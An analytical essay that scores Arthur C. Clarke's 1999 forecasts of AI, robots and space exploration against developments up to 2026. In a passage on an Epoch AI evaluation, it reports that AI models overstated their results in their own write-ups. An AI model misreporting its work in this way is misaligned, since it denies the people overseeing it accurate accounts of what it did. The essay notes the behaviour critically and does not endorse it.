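# Arthur C. Clarke's late forecasts of AI and robots, compared with what happened

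## What Clarke published, and how it can be scored

Arthur C. Clarke (1917–2008) was an English science-fiction writer and populariser of science. In October 1945 he published a paper in the magazine *Wireless World* that proposed relaying radio to the whole globe through three satellites, each 22,300 miles up and keeping pace with the Earth's rotation. He called that paper "the most important thing I ever wrote" in *Sci-fi guru foresees a future of surprises*, an Irish Times interview from the turn of the millennium. Most people know him better for *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), which he wrote with the director Stanley Kubrick. It features HAL, a ship's computer that talks and reasons. Clarke moved to Sri Lanka in 1956 and lived there for the rest of his life.

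In 1999, aged 81, Clarke published a year-by-year history of the century to come, "The Twenty-First Century: A (Very) Brief History". In this essay, the 1999 timeline for short, he forecast human-level artificial intelligence in 2020, a helmet that feeds experience straight into the brain in 2025, and the end of work in 2040. These forecasts are part of a long list, and many of its dates have now passed. People tend to quote them singly, when one has started to look clever or silly.

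### The versions

The timeline is the last chapter of *Greetings, Carbon-Based Bipeds!*, a collection of Clarke's non-fiction that Robinson (1999), in *Space-age Odysseus*, reviewed that October. According to the index of books kept by the science-fiction magazine Locus, the chapter is a reprint of "2001 and Beyond", an article in the *Sunday Telegraph* of 21 February 1999, which is the earliest printing on record. The magazine *Asiaweek* ran a version called "Beyond 2001" on 20 August. Bishop (1999), in *A C Clarke's next 100 years*, copied long excerpts from it to a mailing list in October, adding rude remarks in brackets. In November Spudboy100 (1999), in *future outlooks*, passed on a news report about *Predictions*, an anthology of forecasts by 30 well-known thinkers, which also included some of Clarke's.

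A shorter version followed in *Reader's Digest* in 2001, and Flashbak's *Arthur C. Clarke Predicts The World In 2100* reproduces it. On 30 November 2001, Clarke went through the list again by video and telephone for about 500 students and teachers in Worcester, Massachusetts. The inventor Ray Kurzweil sat on the panel and recorded the dates in *Arthur C. Clarke Offers His Vision of the Future* (2001).

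Those dates hardly changed between versions. In *Asiaweek*, an atomic bomb goes off by accident and devastates a North Korean city in 2009, and the first "quantum generators", household machines that draw electricity from empty space, arrive in 2010. The *Reader's Digest* version puts both events a year earlier and moves the bomb to an unnamed developing country. By the Worcester talk, both were back at their original years. Human-level AI stayed at 2020 in every version that gives it a year.

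The unchanged AI date is weak evidence that Clarke kept rechecking it and kept arriving at 2020. More likely he left it alone. He also told the Worcester audience to expect a clean new energy source, possibly cold fusion, in 2002, which was then a month away. (Cold fusion is the room-temperature nuclear reaction that the chemists Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann claimed to have found in 1989, and that other laboratories could not reliably reproduce.) Someone revising the list against the news would have changed the energy entry first.

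### Whether scoring is fair

Clarke's published statements suggest he would have objected to having his forecasts scored. Chase, in *Sir Arthur C. Clarke*, quotes the book's disclaimer that "no one can predict the future". Clarke had always resisted journalists who called him a prophet, and in his non-fiction he tried to outline possible futures. He had long taken this position. In an earlier article about life in the year 2001, he offered possible futures "without pretending to predict which will come to be", and in 1992 he told TIME that he was an extrapolator, not a predictor.

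A better objection than modesty is that Clarke slanted the list on purpose. In the *Asiaweek* version he says he left out "many interesting and all-too-possible disasters" because optimism might help to bring about the future it describes. A *Haaretz* article carried by the Israeli science site Hayadan (2000) concludes that readers should treat the dates as goals. In *Reader's Digest*, Clarke claimed only that the events "could happen", not that they would, and added that he hoped several would not.

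But he gave exact years, and kept giving them in one outlet after another for nearly three years. He invited readers to "Check me for accuracy", although he set the date for this as 31 December 2100. In the same introduction, he reviewed his own earlier forecasts. In 1971 he had wrongly put the first Mars landing in 1994. In 1951 he had suggested a Moon mission in 1978, which he thought wildly optimistic, but Armstrong and Aldrin landed almost a decade before that. He also took pride in his 1945 proposal for communications satellites. Having claimed credit for that, he could hardly object to someone checking his forecast for 2006.

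It seems fair, then, to score the dates but not Clarke's confidence, since he never said how confident he was. A deliberately cheerful list is also likely to give dates that are too early. A count can show how much weight a year on this list deserves as evidence.

### The rule, tried on coal

Each entry is scored on whether the event happened as Clarke worded it, whether it happened by the year he gave, and whether it happened for the reason he gave. Entries whose year has not yet passed, such as the end of work in 2040, are not scored.

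Clarke predicted that the last coal mine would close in 2006. In *Asiaweek*'s fuller wording, it is the world's last mine and is in India. The event has not happened, and India still mines coal on an enormous scale. The date therefore fails too, and the third test does not apply, though Clarke's reason does explain the miss. He expected low-temperature nuclear reactors to go on sale in 2002 and end the use of fossil fuels, but no such reactor ever reached the market. Bishop replied in brackets in 1999 that people would go on mining coal until it ran out or until resources from space became cheaper, maybe by 2040, and that forecast has held up rather better.

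A more lenient scorer might say Clarke was nine years early, because Britain closed its last deep coal mine in 2015. Futurists get good records from this kind of scoring. Hayadan is similarly lenient about Clarke's forecast of a human clone in 2004. In a later note above the article, it says he "wasn't far wrong", since attempts at cloning continue and strict laws would keep any success quiet. Clarke gets no credit for this under the three tests.

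### The count

The Reader's Digest version has 28 claims due by 2025, if the two or three claims listed under some years are counted separately. Here is how they stood in December 2026.

| Due | Forecast | Event? | On time? | His reason? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Cassini probe begins exploring Saturn's moons and rings | Yes | No (2004) | Yes |
| 2001 | Galileo probe continues surveying Jupiter | Yes | Yes | Yes |
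| 2001 | Life under the ice of Europa, a moon of Jupiter, appears likely | Unclear | Unclear | – |
| 2002 | Low-temperature nuclear power on sale | No | – | – |
| 2003 | Motor industry gets five years to replace fuel-burning engines | No | – | – |
| 2003 | NASA launches the robot Mars Surveyor | No | – | – |
| 2004 | First publicly admitted human clone | No | – | – |
| 2005 | Mars Surveyor sends a sample to Earth | No | – | – |
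| 2006 | Last coal mine closes | No | – | – |
| 2008 | Accidental atomic explosion devastates a city | No | – | – |
| 2008 | All nuclear weapons destroyed | No | – | – |
| 2009 | Quantum generators; central power stations close | No | – | – |
| 2009 | Electronic monitoring all but ends professional crime | No | – | – |
| 2011 | 76-metre octopus filmed | No | – | – |
| 2011 | Probes drill through Europa's ice and find larger animals | No | – | – |
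| 2012 | Aerospace-planes in commercial service | Unclear | No | – |
| 2013 | Prince Harry flies in space | No | – | – |
| 2014 | Work starts on the Hilton Orbiter Hotel | No | – | – |
| 2015 | Complete control of matter at the atomic level | No | – | – |
| 2016 | Megawatt-hour replaces all currencies | No | – | – |
| 2017 | Clarke spends his 100th birthday in the orbiting hotel | No | – | – |
| 2019 | Meteor hits the north polar ice cap | No | – | – |
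| 2019 | Project Spaceguard, to find and deflect asteroids, begins | Unclear | No | No |
| 2020 | AI reaches human level | Unclear | No | None given |
| 2021 | First humans land on Mars | No | – | – |
| 2023 | Dinosaur facsimiles cloned | No | – | – |
| 2024 | Signals from a civilisation at the galactic centre | No | – | – |
| 2025 | Senses understood; Braincap feeds them directly | No | – | – |

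Of the 28 events Clarke forecast, two happened, four are unclear and 22 did not happen. The two that happened were hardly forecasts, because Galileo was already circling Jupiter and Cassini was already on its way to Saturn when he wrote. He said openly that some of the space missions were already scheduled. None of the other 26 forecasts has clearly come true on time.

Four of the forecasts are hard to score. People disagree about whether life on Europa "appears likely". Virgin Galactic began commercial flights to the edge of space in 2023, using a rocket plane that a larger aircraft carries up and drops. A generous reader could count that as an aerospace-plane, eleven years after Clarke's date. Astronomers were already searching for dangerous asteroids in the 1990s, and in 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a probe into an asteroid and changed its orbit. That covers much of what Clarke wanted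 from Spaceguard, but the Arctic catastrophe that was supposed to frighten governments into it never happened. The AI forecast depends on what "human level" means, and Clarke gave no test for it. Its date is easier to score, because no machine in 2020 could do the range of intellectual work that a person can.

Some of Clarke's failed forecasts came closer than others. NASA launched two Mars rovers in 2003, but neither could send back a sample, which Clarke's craft was supposed to do. Clarke also forecast dinosaur "facsimiles" made from computer-generated DNA. In principle, this gets round Inverse's objection to reviving dinosaurs, which is that the oldest DNA anyone has found is 2.4 million years old, while the youngest dinosaur fossils are some 65 million years old. The nearest real case is described in Scientific American's *This Company Claimed to ‘De-extinct’ Dire Wolves. Then the Fighting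 Started*. Colossal Biosciences, a Texas company, edited grey-wolf cells to imitate the extinct dire wolf. Its first two pups were born in October 2024, but they are still wolves, not revived dire wolves.

The count arguably includes jokes and warnings. Chase lists Prince Harry, the Braincap and the dinosaurs under "a few funnies", and Clarke presumably did not want the bomb or the meteor. Excluding all five leaves 21 forecasts, still with no clear success.

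A more serious complaint is that these mistakes are not independent, because six of the entries depend on two energy devices. Clarke expected cold fusion to end the use of coal and fuel-burning engines. He expected the quantum generator to bring control of matter as an "inevitable by-product", and the energy-based currency looks like another consequence. *Always an Eye on the Things to Come*, a 1996 Los Angeles Times profile, traces the generator to Clarke's fascination with research into "vacuum energy". He warned of "another technological Pearl Harbor" from Japan, while many mainstream physicists were sceptical. Kurzweil, writing up the Worcester talk, thought the energy forecasts at least a decade premature and the ones about intelligent machines insightful. Clarke's weakness for fringe physics may therefore be little guide to his judgement of computers, but it doesn't explain all his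 mistakes. His forecasts of nuclear disarmament, an orbiting hotel and a Mars landing, which did not depend on cold fusion, also failed.

The low count matters most for the entries that come close. Suppose each of the 26 forecasts had a one-in-twenty chance of landing near a real event by luck. The chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.95^26, or about 74%. If each had a one-in-fifty chance, the figure would still be 41%. These odds are invented, and the links between the energy entries would change the results somewhat, but a list this long is likely to produce a striking near miss even if its author is only guessing. Dan Luu, a blogger who has graded the predictions of several well-known futurists, makes the same point by noting that someone who is right 4% of the time over 500 predictions can cite 20 hits. A near miss on AI therefore needs support from something besides its date,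 such as reasoning that proved correct or a good record on computers in particular.

### His earlier forecasts

Clarke had been forecasting for half a century by 1999, and his older record looks much better. The main study of it is *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech 2022), a report by the consultancy Arb Research on Clarke, Isaac Asimov and Robert Heinlein, the three most famous science-fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked for it to find out whether thoughtful people can say anything useful about the distant future. He chose the three for their fame as novelists, to avoid picking people already known for being right.

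Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* describes how Arb scored the predictions. Arb collected 475 files of essays, books and interviews in about eight weeks, roughly a third of the three men's non-fiction, and excluded their fiction. The team found predictions by text search and by hand. Contractors helped mark each one correct, incorrect or ambiguous and rate its difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). Most predictions had no clear date, so Arb generally used the author's average time horizon.

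Of Clarke's predictions, 129 were scored correct, 148 incorrect and 48 ambiguous. Leaving out the ambiguous ones, his success rate was 47%, compared with 44% for Asimov and 32% for Heinlein. On purely technological predictions, his rate was 51%. On the hardest ones, he got 14 right and 10 wrong.

Karnofsky was less impressed by the content of Clarke's predictions than by the percentages. Many of the correct ones said in effect that progress would be unexciting, or concerned the details of rocketry. In 1950 Clarke correctly predicted that unmanned craft in orbit would make the first surveys of the planets. His wrong predictions included one from 1949 that robot explorers would be all over Mars by about 1983.

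None of these figures covers the 1999 timeline. Karnofsky counted only predictions made at least 30 years ahead. Any such prediction from 1999 falls due in 2029 or later, and Arb did its scoring in 2022.

Arb's formula divides correct answers by correct plus incorrect ones. By that measure, the Reader's Digest version scores 2 out of 24, or 8%, and 0% without the two probes. Part of the gap between 8% and 47% must come from the dates, since a claim with a year attached is much easier to prove wrong. Part must also come from the subject matter, because the younger Clarke wrote a great deal about rockets, which he understood, while the 1999 list ranges from currency reform to giant octopuses.

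The scorer also matters, perhaps as much as either. Kurzweil's admirers credit him with 86% accuracy, but Luu graded the list they cite and found 7%. Karnofsky reports more favorable assessments of Kurzweil's 1999 book than Luu's. In those, the predictions for 2009 were true about as often as false, but the predictions for 2019 were false almost three times as often as true. Among the futurists whose forecasts were precise enough for Luu to grade, the most accurate scored 10%, including credit for predictions that came true for the wrong reason.

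## Human-level AI in 2020

The fullest wording of Clarke's 2020 entry appeared in *Asiaweek*, and Bishop copied it out. In it, Clarke predicts that artificial intelligence will reach the human level and that Earth will from then on have two intelligent species, "one evolving far more rapidly than biology would ever permit". He also predicts that probes carrying AIs will set off for the nearer stars. The Reader's Digest version on Flashbak mentions the second species but not how fast it evolves. At Worcester, according to Kurzweil, Clarke described the two species as "one biological, and one nonbiological".

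Apart from the probes, Clarke makes three claims here: AI reaches the human level, it becomes a second intelligent species, and it evolves far faster than biology allows. The second doesn't follow from the first, since a machine could match a person without being anything like a species. The third is by far the boldest, because machines that evolve that fast would pass the human level, perhaps within a year or two.

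The rest of the timeline takes almost no account of this. In his article of about 1970 on life in 2001, Clarke named two developments that "make any discussion of the future meaningless": contact with intelligent aliens, and ultra-intelligent machines. In 1999 he predicted the machines for 2020, but continued his forecasts for another eighty years. People land on Mars in 2021, brain research produces the Braincap in 2025, and the intelligent machines hardly appear again, apart from some scouting by robot probes. He can't have given the claim about speed much thought when he wrote the timeline.

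### Where the date came from

Clarke had been predicting dates for AI since at least 1962, when he published *Profiles of the Future*, a book about the limits of technology. In an introduction to the book, quoted in *Quotes* (Arsov, 2025), he says his only concern is "with what, not with when", but the chart at the back gives years.

Two readers have posted copies of that chart. One copy, in Alfonseca's *Predictions by Arthur C. Clarke until 2020 (and beyond)* (2022), is based on press clippings from 1963. The other was posted by tinerj, a member of a pilots' forum. The copies differ in places (one puts fusion power in 1980, the other in 1990), but both put artificial intelligence in 2000 and machines more intelligent than people in 2080.

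Both also have robots and interstellar probes in 2020. The 1999 timeline likewise puts thinking machines and interstellar probes together in its 2020 entry, so Clarke may simply have reused the date. He had reason to look at his old chart that year. He wrote a new foreword for *Profiles* in April 1999, two months after the timeline's first printing, and a catalogue entry, Author Wars' *Chart of the Future (Millennium Edition)*, lists a version of the chart from the same year.

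HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, becomes operational on 12 January 1992 in the film and on the same day in 1997 in the novel. The script had 1991, according to MIT News' *Scientists, fans mark HAL's birthday*. The computer scientist David Stork argues for 1997 in *HAL Origins*, his introduction to a book of essays on HAL, because nobody would send a nine-year-old computer on such a demanding voyage. The dates had to suit a story set in 2001, so on their own they are weak evidence of what Clarke expected. But in a 1999 postscript to *Profiles* he wrote that even 1992 "seemed a reasonable date" while he and Kubrick were working on the script. He added that building a computer like HAL had "proved far more difficult" than any of the enthusiasts for AI imagined, and that some of their predictions now made "embarrassing reading". Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, had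 predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do.

Clarke never doubted that AI would come. In a 1995 interview excerpted by Afflictor, Tod Mesirow asked him whether we would achieve an intelligent computer like HAL. Clarke gave no year, but said that people who say we never will "merely prove that some biological systems don't have much intelligence".

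In December 2001, Clarke gave something like a reason for 2020 when he spoke by audio link to a computing conference in Auckland. According to Griffin's report in the New Zealand Herald, he said that we seemed closer to artificial stupidity at the moment, and that AI "has been 20 years away for the last 50 years", which "would make 2020 a reasonable date". He had used the same phrase about 1992.

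| When Clarke gave the date | Event | Year given | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | Artificial intelligence | 2000 | 38 |
| 1962 | Machines more intelligent than people | 2080 | 118 |
| 1968 (film) | HAL becomes operational | 1992 | 24 |
| 1968 (novel) | HAL becomes operational | 1997 | 29 |
| About 1970 | Ultra-intelligent machines | 2001 | 31 |
| 1999 | Human-level AI | 2020 | 21 |

### A forecast or a rule of thumb?

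The Auckland remark is a joke, and Clarke made it nearly three years after the 2020 forecast was first printed, so it cannot be the whole explanation. But it describes the table fairly well. Except for the 2080 forecast, Clarke always put thinking machines 21 to 38 years ahead, and he moved to a new date when the old ones came close. If AI is possible at all, anyone who keeps doing this will eventually be nearly right.

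*A Conversation with Arthur C. Clarke* (Dreifus, 1999) is an interview from October 1999 in which Clarke still called himself an extrapolator. He once had a trend to extrapolate. In *Profiles* he compared brains with electronics by how tightly each packs its parts. Engineers could fit up to 100,000 components into a cubic foot in the 1950s, around a million in the 1960s and something like a hundred million by the 1970s. The brain, on his figures, has ten billion neurons in a tenth of a cubic foot, or 100 billion per cubic foot, a thousand times the density of 1970s electronics. Since electronics had gained a factor of about a thousand in twenty years, another twenty would bring them to the brain's density in the 1990s, close to HAL's birthdays and to the chart's date of 2000.

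By 1999 this trend had run its course, and no one had built HAL. Clarke's neuron count was also doubtful. The Daily Telegraph's *Hal's heir* (1997) gave the brain at least a thousand billion neurons, a hundred times his number, while later counts put it at about 86 billion. More seriously, an engineer can't work out from a count of parts what program to run on them. Stork complains that Clarke and Kubrick, like nearly everyone in the 1960s, did not understand that software is general-purpose and separable from the hardware.

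Clarke admits in his postscript that the problem was harder than expected, but this doesn't establish whether his forecast should be moved back 20 years or 200. Marvin Minsky, the AI pioneer who had advised Kubrick on the film, thought in 1997 that hard work could produce a truly intelligent system in "four to 400 years", according to The Daily Telegraph. His range was less useful than a date but better reflected what anyone knew. Clarke's 2020 looks like a rule of thumb, possibly applied to a year he already had in mind.

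### How the eighty-year gap disappeared

Clarke's 1962 chart put eighty years between artificial intelligence and machines that surpass us, but he had abandoned that gap by the end of 1968. In *The Mind of the Machine*, an essay for Playboy that year, he argued that machines would rapidly improve themselves once they passed the threshold of intelligence. A computer generation might by then last only a few months, so "ultraintelligent" machines would replace merely intelligent ones within a very few generations.

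Clarke drew on the mathematician Irving John Good, who had called an ultra-intelligent machine "the last invention that man need make". Good reasoned that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine that beats people at all intellectual work can design a better machine, which can design a better one still. Accordingly, in his article of about 1970, Clarke mentions no long period in which machines stay at the human level, and he expects ultra-intelligent machines by 2001, 79 years earlier than the date in the chart.

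Clarke's 1999 mention of a fast-evolving second species expresses the same idea in one clause. The argument for it was in the same book, *Greetings, Carbon-Based Bipeds!*, where Fehlinger (2001), in *A Wicked Remark from Arthur C. Clarke*, found the Playboy essay reprinted. The idea is the best-reasoned part of the 2020 entry. It explains why superior machines should follow soon after human-level ones, but not when human-level ones will arrive. One weakness is that a machine might match most people at most things and still be poor at AI research.

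### What the other forecasters thought

Clarke's forecast was early even for an enthusiast. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. In his book *Robot* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec expected machines to reason like people by about 2040.

Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) also gives a forecast for about 2020, when he expected $1,000 to buy the computing capacity of a human brain. He estimated that capacity at 20 million billion calculations per second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. He then extrapolated the falling price of computing to get the date. He expected the software to take until 2029, by which time he thought a machine would pass for human in conversation.

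Clarke's date is therefore the same as Kurzweil's date for the hardware, without the nine years Kurzweil added for the harder part. Clarke may have borrowed the date, but the match could easily be a coincidence. Kurzweil's reaction to the Worcester talk is a little odd, given this difference. He thought many of the forecasts about intelligent machines showed a "keen understanding of the acceleration of technological progress", and he did not object to an AI date nine years earlier than his own, perhaps out of politeness to a fellow panellist.

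### What the machines of 2020 could do

The most capable general-purpose system of 2020 was GPT-3, which OpenAI announced that May. It is a language model, a neural network trained on hundreds of billions of words of text to predict the next word. Given a few examples, it could attempt tasks that nobody had programmed it to do, such as translation or arithmetic. In OpenAI's tests, it got almost all two-digit sums right, about 80% of three-digit sums, and less than 10% of five-digit sums. Readers who tried to distinguish its short news articles from human-written ones were right 52% of the time, slightly better than guessing.

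GPT-3 had little understanding of what it was writing about. When the programmer Kevin Lacker asked it in the summer of 2020 who had been president of the United States in 1600, it answered Queen Elizabeth I. It could process only about 1,500 words at a time and remembered nothing from one conversation to the next.

AlphaFold 2, from Google's laboratory DeepMind, was superhuman at predicting the shapes of proteins but could do nothing else. Proteins are chains that fold into complicated shapes, and biologists can spend months or years working out a single shape in the laboratory. In November 2020 AlphaFold 2 won an international contest to predict these shapes from the sequence of the chain, and for about two-thirds of the proteins its predictions were about as accurate as experimental results.

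Nobody could have given either system an ordinary office job. The remaining question is how many years early Clarke was.

### Three tests in December 2026

In the Playboy essay, Clarke had discussed one possible test of human-level AI. The mathematician Alan Turing had proposed that a judge converse by teleprinter with an unseen partner, and that if the judge can't tell whether the partner is a person or a machine, the machine is thinking. Clarke wanted the conversation to last some hours and cover "the whole arena of human affairs". Shorter or narrower tests didn't impress him. When 60% of the patients interviewed by a psychiatric program called Doctor refused to believe it was a machine, he concluded only that most conversation takes little intelligence.

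*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), by the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, reports a short version of the test. Each judge talked with a person and a machine at once for five minutes, then decided which was the person. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73% of the time when the researchers had told it to play a humanlike character, and 36% of the time when they had not. By this test, Clarke's forecast was five years too early. The error is larger by his own standard, which was a test lasting several hours, though probably not by much.

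Mathematics is a harder test, and charm doesn't help with it. In 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the top contest for school students. In November 2026 the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, was proved with AI. Clarke's date of 2020 was therefore five years too early for AI to match gifted teenagers at mathematics, and six years too early for it to match the best mathematicians.

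A sceptic could object that success in one field doesn't amount to human-level AI, just as success at chess didn't. Clarke anticipated this objection in 1968, when he wrote that once a computer became world champion, the die-hards would say that chess doesn't involve real thinking. The objection has some force, since Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could only play chess. It is weaker against the systems of 2026, which can also hold a conversation and write software.

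The strictest test is whether a machine can do the whole range of intellectual work that people do. One measure is the length of the tasks it can finish. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the evaluation group METR timed skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, then found the task length at which each AI model succeeds half the time. That length was about nine seconds for GPT-3 and about an hour for the best model of early 2025. As of December 2026, the strongest AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

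Long, clearly specified tasks are still only part of most jobs. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still did not fully solve the task.

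Nearly all humans would score zero, so this doesn't show that the models are below human level. Their write-ups overstated the results, which counts against them more. An employer can more easily work around an employee who fails at very hard problems than one who misreports how they went.

Clarke's error on the strictest test is still growing, but the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects it to stop soon. The group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) reports that all its authors think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Clarke was seven years early if AI passes the strictest test in 2027, and at least eight if it passes later. Until November 2026, the forecasters had expected later dates.

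Clarke's forecast of "two intelligent species" is harder to score. Machines now do much of the work that needs intelligence, but companies build them, own them and switch them off, so "species" is a generous word. His claim about speed is easy to grant in a weak sense, since AI went from GPT-3 to the Riemann hypothesis in six years, and biology changes very little in that time. But his 1968 argument depends on machines improving themselves, and in 2026 people still direct the research, although AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. The AI Futures Project bases its new dates mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's work, which is roughly how Clarke's chain reaction would begin.

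### Did he foresee how it would happen?

The systems that came close to fulfilling the forecast learned from enormous quantities of data, mostly text that people had written. Clarke's timeline doesn't say how human-level AI would be achieved, so it didn't predict this approach. Other experts in the 1990s disagreed about the method, and *HAL Origins* describes their plans. Kurzweil wanted to scan a human brain and copy it, Doug Lenat wanted to enter common-sense knowledge by hand until the computer could learn more by reading, and Minsky thought the field had neglected the general principles of learning and reasoning.

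Clarke had written a better account thirty years earlier, in the novel *2001*. In it, Minsky and Good show in the 1980s how to generate neural networks automatically, in accordance with any learning program. Engineers then grow artificial brains by a process much like the development of a human brain, and nobody can ever know the precise details of the result. This is a good description of how companies now train AI models and of why researchers struggle to explain what goes on inside them. Clarke deserves credit for it, although it comes from fiction and his main argument in *Profiles* was about packing components.

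Clarke missed the role of data. According to tinerj's copy, the 1962 chart also has a global library in 2010, and GPT-3 learned from something similar. But when Clarke described this library in his article of about 1970, he expected it to revolutionise scholarship, with people dialling a number to call up any book ever printed. He did not suggest that a machine might learn to think by reading the books.

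## Robots, star probes and the end of work

Robots play a small part in Clarke's timeline. In the *Reader's Digest* version they appear only in space, bringing rock back from Mars and drilling through the ice of Europa. Bishop's excerpts from *Asiaweek* add the star probes, but no factory or household robots. Clarke attributes the end of work, in 2040, to the Universal Replicator, a machine that builds any object from raw materials. He doesn't credit robots or human-level AI, which in his timeline has existed for twenty years by then.

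Clarke tended to imagine household help as animals. In the 1999 edition of *Profiles of the Future*, excerpted by Arsov, he had little doubt that our descendants would use intelligent animals for jobs that would otherwise need very expensive robots. He had also suggested monkey servants in the 1960s, which Flashbak notes we still don't have. According to Hayadan, he predicted that there would be cloned dinosaurs in 2023 and that people would keep small ones as watchdogs.

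### Why send machines?

Clarke argues for sending machines into space in "The Obsolescence of Man", a chapter of *Profiles*. People can live unprotected in only a tiny part of the universe. If the known universe shrank to the size of the Earth, that part would be about as big as an atom. Human explorers must therefore spend most of their effort on staying alive. Machines can stand much wider extremes of temperature, pressure and gravity, and they can wait through the centuries a voyage to the stars might take. Clarke concludes that people may explore space, but only "creatures of metal and plastic" can conquer it.

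In *Tomorrow's Explorers*, an introduction to a book of space-probe photographs, Clarke (2003) repeated much of this almost word for word and added an argument from history. Dogs and chimpanzees went into space first, people followed, and after the last Moon landing only machines left for other worlds. He thought this coincidence was too remarkable to be meaningless. A more ordinary explanation is that machines are cheaper and don't have to be brought home.

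Clarke's timeline doesn't follow his argument. It has people on Mars, Europa and Titan by 2057, landing on Halley's Comet in 2061 and leaving for the stars in 2095. (Robinson found no colonies beyond the Earth in the book's last chapter, but Hayadan's summary lists permanent ones on the Moon in 2051.) Elsewhere in *Profiles*, Clarke doubts that we will leave Jupiter to robots, because people will have to rescue them when they get into trouble. So far, events have fit his argument better than his timeline. Machines have visited every planet, and nobody has landed on another world since 1972.

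### Mars and Europa

Clarke expected a Mars sample in 2005. He was following NASA's plan to launch sample-collecting missions in 2003 and 2005 and have the rocks on Earth by 2008. NASA dropped the plan after losing two Mars spacecraft in late 1999. As of December 2026, no one has brought a sample back.

The rover Perseverance landed on Mars in February 2021 and has been drilling rock samples and sealing them in tubes. One sample, from July 2024, has spots of a kind that microbes often make on Earth, though chemistry without life could also produce them. NASA had hoped to return samples in 2031 at the earliest, but the estimated cost rose to as much as $11 billion and the date slipped to 2040, according to a Chinese news report (凤凰网, *取消带回！NASA疑找到火星生命*, 2026). Congress ended support for the programme in January 2026 (Brown, *The programme to return Perseverance's rock samples from Mars was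 cancelled*, 2026). In November NASA began looking for other ways to get the samples home (Smith, *NASA Looking for New Ways to Return Perseverance Samples From Mars*, 2026). China's Tianwen-3 mission aims to return its own samples in 2031, which would be 26 years after Clarke's date.

Clarke was right that robots could do this sort of job. They have brought back material from a comet, three asteroids and the far side of the Moon. Mars is harder because its gravity is more than twice the Moon's, so leaving its surface takes a much more powerful rocket.

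The Europa forecast is much further off. Clarke predicted that robot probes would drill through the moon's ice in 2011 and find large animals underneath. NASA's Europa Clipper left Earth in October 2024 and should reach Jupiter in April 2030. It will fly past Europa 49 times, without landing, to study whether the moon could support life. The ice is probably 15 to 30 kilometres thick. The deepest hole drilled on Earth goes down about 12 kilometres, and a crew was on site to repair the drill. No space agency has scheduled a mission to drill through Europa's ice.

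### Probes to the stars

In the *Asiaweek* version, probes carrying AIs set off for the nearer stars in 2020, but in reality none did. The probes would also have to be fast, because the people who leave in 2095 are heading for star systems that robot probes "have already found promising", which gives the probes 75 years to arrive and report. Alpha Centauri, the nearest system, is about 4.4 light-years away, so the report would take 4.4 years to come back. That leaves 70.6 years for the journey, so the probes must average 4.4/70.6, or about 6.2%, of the speed of light.

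| Probe | Speed | Share of light speed | Time to cover the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager 1 | 17 km/s | 0.006% | About 77,000 years |
| Clarke's probes, at the slowest | 18,600 km/s | 6.2% | 71 years |
| Breakthrough Starshot (planned) | 60,000 km/s | 20% | 22 years |

Clarke's probes would have to travel about a thousand times as fast as Voyager 1 without the "space drive", which he doesn't expect until 2095. The best-known plan for reaching such speeds was Breakthrough Starshot, which the investor Yuri Milner announced in 2016, promising $100 million. Lasers on the ground would push sails carrying chips of about a gram each. A chip that small could take pictures but probably couldn't hold a human-level mind. The project never launched a probe towards a star, and by 2025 it had quietly gone on hold.

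AI has had a modest role on Mars. In December 2025 engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to plan two drives for the Perseverance rover. Claude analysed images from orbit, identified hazards and chose waypoints. The engineers checked the route in a simulation, and the rover covered 456 metres over the two days. The model stayed on Earth, so this fell short of a probe carrying an AI. Simpler software on board already steers the rover around obstacles, because a radio signal takes between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars. In *Profiles*, Clarke uses this delay to argue that people on different planets could never hold a conversation, but it is arguably a better reason for putting intelligence on a probe than the patience of machines.

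### Robots on Earth

In tinerj's copy of Clarke's 1962 chart, the entry for 2020 is just "robots", but the copy in *Predictions by Arthur C. Clarke until 2020 (and beyond)* has "intelligent robots" there and lists "humanoid robots" in 1980. The second version makes more sense, because General Motors had put a robot arm called Unimate to work in 1961, so the 2020 entry can't have meant factory robots. Clarke apparently expected robots shaped like people first, and intelligent ones forty years later.

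Humanoid robots exist, but few of them do paid work. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 in 2025, many of them to laboratories, schools and entertainers. Factories installed 542,000 conventional industrial robots in 2024. Videos of humanoids dancing or running show that balance is largely solved, but not that anyone would pay to have a humanoid do a job.

Humanoid robots now do paid work, but only a narrow range of tasks. Agility Robotics hires out its robot Digit to a warehouse near Atlanta, where by November 2025 it had moved more than 100,000 plastic crates in about 17 months. That is about 200 a day, which one person could probably move in a morning. Figure, another American company, says its robots loaded more than 90,000 metal parts during an 11-month trial at a BMW factory. In October 2025, the company 1X began taking orders for Neo, a $20,000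 humanoid for the home. When Neo can't do a chore, an employee can take over by remote control.

Driverless taxis are much further along. Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. In February 2026 it was giving more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. It is now an ordinary paid service, though staff still send the cars guidance remotely when the software has trouble.

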